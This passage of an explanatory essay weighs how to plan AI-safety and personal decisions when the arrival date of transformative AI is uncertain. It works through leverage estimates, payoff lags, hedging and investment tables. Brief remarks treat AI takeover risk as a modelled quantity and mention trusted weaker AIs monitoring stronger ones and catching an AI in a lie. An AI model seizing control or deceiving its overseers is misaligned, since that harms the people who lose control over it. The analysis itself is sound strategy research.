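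Delaney adds that many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later. Some kinds of work, such as building a movement, can't succeed quickly however many people join. If the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI, campaigners may do better under a later government.

However, a donor gains less from growth when everyone else's spending on the problem grows too. If both grow sixfold, each dollar does a sixth as much good under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, and the donor gains nothing by waiting. In an online discussion of which dates to prepare for, one participant guessed that a world with 20 years to prepare might devote nearly 1,000 times as much total effort to AI safety as a world with five. He suggested dividing the value of direct work by ten for every decade its effect is delayed, while another participant suggested dividing it by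 three to five. But a 1,000-fold difference would require growth of well over 50% a year, more than twice the top of the range that MacAskill and Taylor give.

Investors might do better than the field as a whole. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about early-stage research, MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a philanthropist who takes advanced AI seriously could plausibly expect returns of 10 to 100 times. They argue for spending most of the money during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, instead of before it. But such returns would presumably depend more on AI succeeding than on it arriving late. The prospect of these returns gives donors a reason to save some money for the intelligence explosion, whenever it comes, though if it comes sooner, they may have less time to spend the money well.

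### Three dates and two sets of guesses

In their January 2026 note, MacAskill and Taylor compared leverage in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each date is.

If human-level AI arrives by 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it. AI will then improve rapidly, probably through better software, in a world with no binding treaties on advanced AI and little preparation by governments. People concerned about safety will have plenty of money but won't be able to spend most of it in time. If it arrives in 2035, society will have had a decade to get used to AI, progress after automation will probably be slower, and there is a substantial chance that China will be ahead. If it arrives in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress will probably be slower still, so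 people may be able to put large numbers of human-level AI workers to use before anything far more capable exists.

MacAskill and Taylor distinguish between preventing an AI takeover and improving the future that follows if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a coup. The value of each kind of work has two parts:

**preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover**

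**improving the future = increase in the value of a future without takeover × probability of avoiding takeover**

Arguments about early dates usually concern only the reduction in risk. The authors wanted to know whether the value of a future without takeover also depends on the date. They set the value of the future after a takeover at 0 and the value of the best achievable future at 1. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best, and that reaching one requires four conditions. Each author guessed the probability of each condition, assuming no takeover and that all the earlier conditions were met.

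| | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls the world | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reflection and bargaining go well | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
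| **Value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

In her first row, for 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and a 22% chance that fewer than 20 people would then seize control. For China, she puts the same two chances at 10% and about 50%. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding such a seizure. By 2045, the American coup risk falls to 7%, but China's chance of dominance rises to 50%. In both authors' estimates, 2035 is the best of the three dates because it avoids much of the haste of 2027 while giving authoritarian governments less influence than they would have in 2045.

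MacAskill's values are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he doubts that enough powerful people will have good values. That doesn't matter for choosing between dates, which depends only on the ratios. Taylor's ratio of 2035 to 2027 is 0.27 / 0.21, or 1.29. If the two dates were equally likely, someone should prefer to work on 2027 only if she could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there. MacAskill's ratio is 0.068 / 0.044, so his threshold is 54%. To prefer 2045 to 2035, she would need a reduction 93% larger on Taylor's numbers and 58% larger on MacAskill's. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower her 93% to about 75%.)

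The authors give different advice to researchers and funders. They think researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once may well achieve 50% more by preparing for the early date. If AI arrives soon, skilled people are likely to be scarce but money is not, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. The authors therefore advise funders to give more weight to 2035, when there will have been time to build organisations and perhaps to hire AI researchers in large numbers.

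For people trying to improve a future without takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on arrival dates around 2045. They expect the risk of takeover to be lower by then, partly because slower progress makes it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Today's systems may be unusually easy to make safe because they learn from human writing, but MacAskill and Taylor give this less weight. They couldn't tell whether people doing this work would achieve more or less if AI arrived later. Understanding should improve, but the safety community now has close ties to the leading companies and would probably have less influence over a government project, especially a Chinese one.

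Forethought published this as a rough note, and the authors warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Before they made the estimates, they thought later dates would probably come out best. If Taylor had kept the chance that reflection and bargaining go well at 55% in 2045, instead of lowering it to 40%, that alone would have raised her value for 2045 to 0.22, slightly above her value for 2027.

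The results also depend on the assumption that only near-best futures matter much. If someone thought all futures without a takeover, a tiny ruling group or another global catastrophe were about equally good, they would use only the first two rows. The advantage of 2035 over 2027 would then shrink to about 4% on Taylor's numbers and 6% on MacAskill's, so even a small advantage in reducing the risk would justify aiming at 2027.

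### Putting probability back in

MacAskill and Taylor left out how likely each date is, so nobody can choose a date from their multipliers alone. The table below combines Taylor's values with invented probabilities and risk reductions. The weights are in percentage points of risk multiplied by the value of the future.

| Arrival | Probability | Risk reduction | Value of the future | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
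| 2027 | 25% | 1.5 points | 0.21 | 0.0788 |
| 2035 | 35% | 1 point | 0.27 | 0.0945 |
| 2045 | 40% | 0.8 points | 0.14 | 0.0448 |

The middle date has the greatest weight, and the most probable date has the least. For the early date to match the middle one, the person would have to cut the risk in 2027 by 1.8 points instead of 1.5, or by nearly 2.2 points on MacAskill's values. Even at 1.5 points, the early date would have the greatest weight on Taylor's values if its probability rose above 30% and the probability of 2035 stayed the same. Someone who revised her timeline after METR's November report might therefore have to change her plans.

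She might also change the weights if she counts only people now alive. The long-term value of the future is then left out. With the same forecast and the same ability to reduce the risk, the weights become 0.375 for 2027, 0.35 for 2035 and 0.32 for 2045, so the earliest date gets slightly more weight than the later ones.

The reduction she can achieve in 2027 can also change. When the note appeared, about 23 months remained before the end of 2027, but only about 13 remained after the November forecasts. Unless she had already started, she would probably achieve less in the time left. News that makes early arrival more likely can therefore come too late to make working on it more worthwhile.

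### Disagreements about where to put effort

Greenblatt thinks most people in the field should focus on early arrival dates, both because work aimed at them has more leverage and because he considers them likely enough. The counterargument he takes most seriously is that a large share of the work should go towards improving the future, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He accepts neither claim but says he is very uncertain.

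Ord thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for early arrival, but he worries that AI safety specialists are already betting on it when they should only be hedging against it. If he is right, work on later dates may be more neglected than the models suggest. Cotton-Barratt's first model measures all the effort a problem will ever receive, but a late problem may get plenty eventually and still have hardly anybody laying the groundwork now. Coefficient Giving's post is milder, since its author isn't sure the field's current division of effort is far from the one in the adjusted table.

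A popular argument for giving early dates more weight is that work for them has to happen now, while work for later dates can wait. Delaney agrees that it is easier to switch from an early plan to a late one than the other way round, but he makes an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end. MacAskill and Taylor likewise warn against assuming that all work for later dates can be put off without loss. Work that takes a long time should start now even if the later dates are right.

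Planning for early dates may also do harm. One reader objected to Greenblatt that Anthropic and other companies appear to use the prospect of early AI to justify building it themselves, which brings it closer. Another replied that the companies would build it whatever reasons they gave. That may not be true, because a company needs staff and investors, and the justification may persuade some of them. The objection doesn't apply to a researcher who teaches the public to recognise dangerous AI, but it may apply to one who helps a company reach the frontier sooner.

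All these calculations treat the arrival date as fixed, although people can change it. Another critic argued that the less time there is to solve the technical problem, the stronger the case for slowing development instead. Taylor values the future 0.06 more if AI comes in 2035 than in 2027, but that difference may not measure the benefit of a deliberate delay. Her estimates describe worlds where AI happens to arrive late, partly because it is harder to improve, and slower progress is one reason she thinks those worlds are safer. If governments delayed AI by eight years and then lifted the restrictions, it might still improve as rapidly as in the 2027 scenario. The extra years would help only to the extent that people used them to prepare or kept control of the pace afterwards.

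Delaney finds the arguments for early dates slightly stronger. As a rough rule, he suggests that people plan around the 30th percentile of their timeline, the date by which they think AI has a 30% chance of arriving. He admits that this is very simplistic, and that people with identical forecasts should still specialise, with employees of leading AI companies preparing for very early dates and high-school students for later ones. A reader wanted a more practical guide, a table rating particular actions against each range of dates. An action that scored well in every column would suit somebody with no idea when AI will arrive.

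## Choosing between quick and slow actions when the date is unknown

Training new safety researchers might do more good than testing this year's AI models, but only if the students finish in time. The time between starting an action and its having an effect is its payoff lag. If we assume that the action achieves nothing when transformative AI arrives before the lag is over, then:

**expected benefit = benefit if in time × probability that AI arrives after the payoff lag**

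Suppose the training would do 3 units of good but take five years to have an effect, while the same effort spent on testing would do 1 unit of good almost immediately. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that transformative AI is more than five years away should choose the training, because its expected value is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units, compared with 1 for the testing. The testing is better only if that chance is below one third.

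Only a fairly short timeline brings it that low. If AI has a constant 20% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the median arrival date is about three years away, and the chance of getting through five years without it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The training is then worth 0.98 units, almost the same as the testing. If someone's median moved from five years away to three and a half, the value of the training would fall from 1.5 units to 1.1, and they should still choose the training.

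Most projects deliver some of their value before they end. If the training produced 0.6 units at the end of each year for five years, instead of 3 units at the end of the fifth, its expected value would be 1.6 units even with a 20% chance of arrival each year. A campaigner for a pause in AI development complains that people overlook this. She has seen them give up projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which tend to be worse, since people would probably have been doing the faster projects already if they were better.

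### Planning with a broad timeline

In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, Ord argues that most people should consider a broad range of dates instead of adopting a short or long timeline. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, so anyone who settles on a narrow range must assume that many equally informed people are wrong. Individual experts also give wide ranges. Ord converted the Kokotajlo forecast described earlier into American presidential terms, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Under this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

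Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to 100 years. He chose that threshold because he wants to know the date by which people's work has to have had its effect. His forecast gives these results for actions with different lags:

| Payoff lag | Chance of being in time | How many times better than a quick action it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 90% | 1.1 |
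| 5 years | 80% | 1.25 |
| 12 years | 50% | 2 |
| 100 years | 10% | 10 |

The five-year lag is Ord's estimate of the time from planning a book to its having a real influence. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another. He now considers that a mistake, since a 1 in 5 chance of being too late leaves a new book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. Even then, a project that would otherwise have ten times the impact of the quick alternative would have five times the impact.

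Ord gives some encouraging examples of slow work. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord about a field he was trying to found called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But many people who try to start a movement or a field attract hardly anyone, so the benefit in the formula has to be an average that includes the failures. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI.

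The training programme would also have been the better choice on Kokotajlo's March forecast. He gave slightly under a 50% chance that AI would take more than five years, which makes the training worth roughly 1.4 units. He has since moved his dates earlier, so the testing may well be better on his current forecast.

Ord warns governments against two mistakes. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date they like. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as though it won't, just because the experts say it might not. The second is to wait until the experts are certain. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will be possible. Forecasts have kept shifting since he wrote that. The AI Futures Project reported in April that Kokotajlo had moved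 his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's August update moved his dates slightly earlier again.

### Hedges, portfolios and actions that suit any date

Ord told Wiblin that a town needs an evacuation plan now if experts disagree about whether a nearby volcano will erupt within a year or in ten. The town should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, although these will take too long to help if the eruption comes soon. The evacuation plan is a hedge against an early eruption and may turn out to be unnecessary. For AI, Ord takes hedging to mean putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because society will be least prepared for them.

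How much more effort should go to early arrival depends on how quickly extra effort becomes less useful. Suppose that 100 people are available, and that AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. Each doubling of the number of people preparing for early arrival does 2 units of good if AI arrives early, and each doubling for late arrival does 1 unit if it arrives late. People should then be divided in proportion to 0.2 × 2 and 0.8 × 1, with 33 preparing for early arrival and 67 for late. If a doubling were worth the same for both dates, only 20 would prepare for early arrival.

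Ord would have people specialise so that each plausible date has someone preparing for it, rather than have each person spend a third of the week on early dates. A diplomat who also tested AI models two days a week would probably do both jobs badly. Those who can achieve something now should keep at it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to rise to a senior government post over ten years, shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first.

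He thinks fear of regret puts people off slow projects. Someone who spends four years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete may feel like a "chump", but the decision could still have been right when they made it. That risk is easier to accept as part of a group, because other people are preparing for the early date.

Greenblatt, as we saw, wants most people to prepare for early dates, partly because he thinks such work transfers better to late ones than the reverse. To see how much this could matter, suppose the testing is worth 4 units if AI arrives within five years, when few others will have had time to prepare. If its methods stay useful, it is still worth 2 units if AI arrives later:

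**0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 units**

That is exactly what the training is worth. If the methods would be obsolete after five years, the testing is worth only 0.8 units, and the training is worth three times as much.

Some work aimed at early dates will surely still be useful if the date turns out to be late. A method for catching one AI system in a lie may well help with its successors, whereas a book is no help if the date comes before it is finished. But Ord points out that large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote his essay, and that different companies may be ahead in another nine. Close relations with today's chief executives might then be of little use. Work aimed at early dates can also do harm later. America restricted sales of advanced chips to China with early dates in mind, according to Ord, and by 2035 China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry.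 People may also stop listening to campaigners who name a year that then passes quietly.

An action is robust if it does a useful amount of good no matter when AI arrives. Ord's proposal that the industry treat it as shameful to train models whose reasoning nobody can follow seems to fit. Today's most capable models reason in human language, which researchers can read for signs of trouble. If companies kept to this norm, they would be safer at once, and Ord expects it to become harder to break the longer it lasts.

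The campaigner for a pause says that her demand is also robust because it doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become. The demand is plausibly robust, but the effects of a long halt may depend on the date. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but admits that it could leave many companies just below the limit, with ever more computing power and ready to race when the limit is lifted. Robust actions also aren't always best. The original testing programme was worth 1 unit whenever AI arrived, but a training programme with a 20% chance of achieving nothing was still the better choice.

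### When to wait and when not to

Waiting is worthwhile when you'll learn something that could change your decision while it's still open. Suppose a foundation's training programme has a 50% chance of being worth 6 units and a 50% chance of being worth nothing, so the average is 3, as before. A one-year pilot would show whether the programme works. If the pilot fails, the foundation can pay for the testing instead, provided AI hasn't arrived.

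| Yearly chance that AI arrives | Train now | Test now | Run the pilot, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.32 | 1 | 2.68 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |

At 5% or 20%, the foundation should run the pilot, because it gains more from avoiding a useless programme than it loses from a year's delay. At 30%, it should pay for the testing immediately. If the foundation spent the year waiting for forecasters to agree on a date instead of running a pilot, it would probably learn little.

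Waiting is most dangerous for actions that take a long time, because nobody can tell when the last chance to start them has passed. If the earthworks take three years, the town must begin at least three years before the eruption, and nobody knows when that is. A treaty between America and China has the same problem. Each side would need to check that the other was complying, and Ord complains that people declare this impossible after thinking about it for less than a day. During the Cold War, when both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear bombers, somebody eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with ideas like that only after working on a problem for a long time. Paying a few people to start now is cheap, and gives governments a better chance of reaching an agreement if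 they later want one.

The same reasoning can favour delay in building AI. A company that holds back a model this month can release it next month, but once it has published a model for anyone to download, it can't take it back. The chance of learning more is therefore a reason to postpone steps that nobody can undo, as well as to start preparations that take a long time. But during a delay, a rival may pull ahead, and patients may die waiting for treatments that AI could have found.

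### Not knowing the odds is no reason to expect safety

Some people go further than Ord and say that nobody can predict anything useful about AI. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) recommended "radical agnosticism". He argued that no one foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that no one can foresee what AI will do. He considered extinction a distant possibility, but thought the same of every other specific future, so he didn't think the possibility alone should sway us much. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

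Scott Alexander accused Tyler Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. People commit the fallacy when they reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander says that people had done this with AI timelines for years. He points out that if you really have no idea when something will happen, it may happen soon.

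His main example is a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or kill everyone. These stories needn't be equally likely, so even if killing everyone is only one of a hundred, that doesn't make its probability 1%. If it did, we could make ourselves safer just by inventing more harmless stories.

We can't get a reassuring figure from history either. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one, and he says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. To choose between these figures, we need an argument for grouping AI with the inventions or with the new species. Alexander's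 own estimate of the extinction risk was 33%.

Alexander is less convincing when he says that we should give a statement a 50% probability when we are totally uncertain about it. If we ask whether AI will kill everyone, that rule gives 50%. If we ask whether it will kill everyone, some people or nobody, and treat the three answers as equally likely, the probability that it will kill everyone is one third. Alexander rightly objected to counting stories about the aliens, and his rule has a similar flaw. Ignorance alone is no more reason for a high estimate of the risk than for a low one.

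Cowen called the post a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said that Alexander had ignored Knightian uncertainty (the kind to which nobody can attach a probability), competition from China, and the fact that AI was coming anyway. Cowen based his case for going ahead on more than ignorance. He also thought that the stable world most Americans had grown up in was ending whatever they did, so they could either get something in return or get nothing. He supported AI safety work and had funded some of it.

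But Cowen applies his agnosticism selectively. In the same essay, he expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which he can't foresee if nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of such a technology. He does allow for short-term predictions, which may cover his claim that Washington wouldn't stop AI. But engineers can make short-term predictions about danger too. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* observed that they can tell a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation.

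In his reply to Alexander, Cowen also suggested that people can't make AI safer until they have seen more of its progress. That is a good reason to delay some work, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, but it doesn't justify putting off training the people who will do the testing. His argument also implies that companies should stop to study each new system before building the next, because otherwise they won't learn anything from the extra progress in time to make AI safer.

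### Education, saving and children

The delay before an action pays off matters in personal decisions too. Suppose a four-year degree costs a student £60,000 in fees and lost wages, then adds £10,000 a year to her income for 40 years. Without AI, she would earn an extra £400,000. If each year brings a 5% chance that AI makes the degree worthless, her expected extra income is about £135,000, and the degree is still a good investment. At 10% it falls to about £58,000, slightly less than the cost, and at 20% to about £16,000. A shorter course, or one she would enjoy for its own sake, is much easier to justify at these odds.

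Zvi thinks catastrophe is very likely if companies build AGI reasonably soon, yet most of his recommendations in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* are conventional. He thinks a normal life is worth living even if the risk is very high, partly because a normal future could still happen. He advises people to stay flexible and to consider AI when choosing a new career, but not to leave their jobs yet. He also recommended learning to code, which now looks doubtful as a career plan. A student who started a four-year computing degree in 2026 would graduate in 2030, two years after Kokotajlo's April median forecast for when a leading company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI.

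Zvi tells people to keep saving. An American who needs the money early can empty a retirement account in about a week for a 10% penalty plus tax, so saving rules out few options. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 must be able to repay it if 2033 turns out to be a normal year, so borrowing gives her less extra money to spend than it seems. The Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* also discusses saving and investing as personal preparation, along with skills, networks and resilience.

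People have wrongly expected catastrophe to come soon before. Zvi mentions that the RAND Corporation's nuclear strategists didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb, recalled that when he saw people building a bridge soon after the war, he thought they were crazy because it would all be destroyed. Almost forty years later, he was glad they had gone ahead. We only hear such stories because there was no nuclear war, so they don't prove that the builders judged the odds correctly. But a bridge is useful every year it stands, so it can be worth building even if it may not last.

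Some people who expect a catastrophe plan mainly for the futures they would survive. Money that you won't be there to spend is worth nothing to you, and leaving it out can reverse a decision. Suppose you are choosing between AI shares and bonds to sell in 2040, and in one future the shares soar just before everyone dies:

| | Catastrophe (40%) | AI boom without catastrophe (20%) | Ordinary future (40%) | Average over all futures | Average with catastrophe counted as zero |
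|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | £10,000 | £4,000 | £500 | £5,000 | £1,000 |
| Bonds | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £1,200 |

OpenAI shares look far less attractive once you exclude the money you could never use. One couple sold theirs in 2025 largely for this reason. They thought that if they were still around to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares would probably have become worthless.

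A lower chance of survival weakens the case for saving, because you give up the money now whatever happens but benefit from it later only if you live. At a 60% chance of survival, £100 saved has to be worth at least £167 to you later to make up for not spending it now.

All this changes for someone who cares about other people. Shares that rise sharply shortly before a catastrophe could pay for a last effort to prevent it, so the £10,000 that was worthless to a selfish investor might be the most valuable money in the table. Zvi warns, however, that buying shares in an AI company short of cash can also speed up AI. Anyone deciding whether to try to prevent a catastrophe should also count the futures that end in one, because the benefit of prevention is that people survive who would otherwise have died. A selfish man of 90 may care little whether humanity dies out in 2050, but if he counts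 others, 8 billion lives are at stake whether or not he is still alive then.

Zvi tells people who wonder whether to have children that they should. He thinks children make their parents' lives and the world better even if the world then ends, and says he would rather exist for a short time than not at all. Much of that benefit comes early, since parents can enjoy a child's company from the first year. Some people doubt that a short life is better for the child than none, and they will give more weight to the chance of an early death. Couples who want children but wait for experts to agree about AI may become too old to have any.
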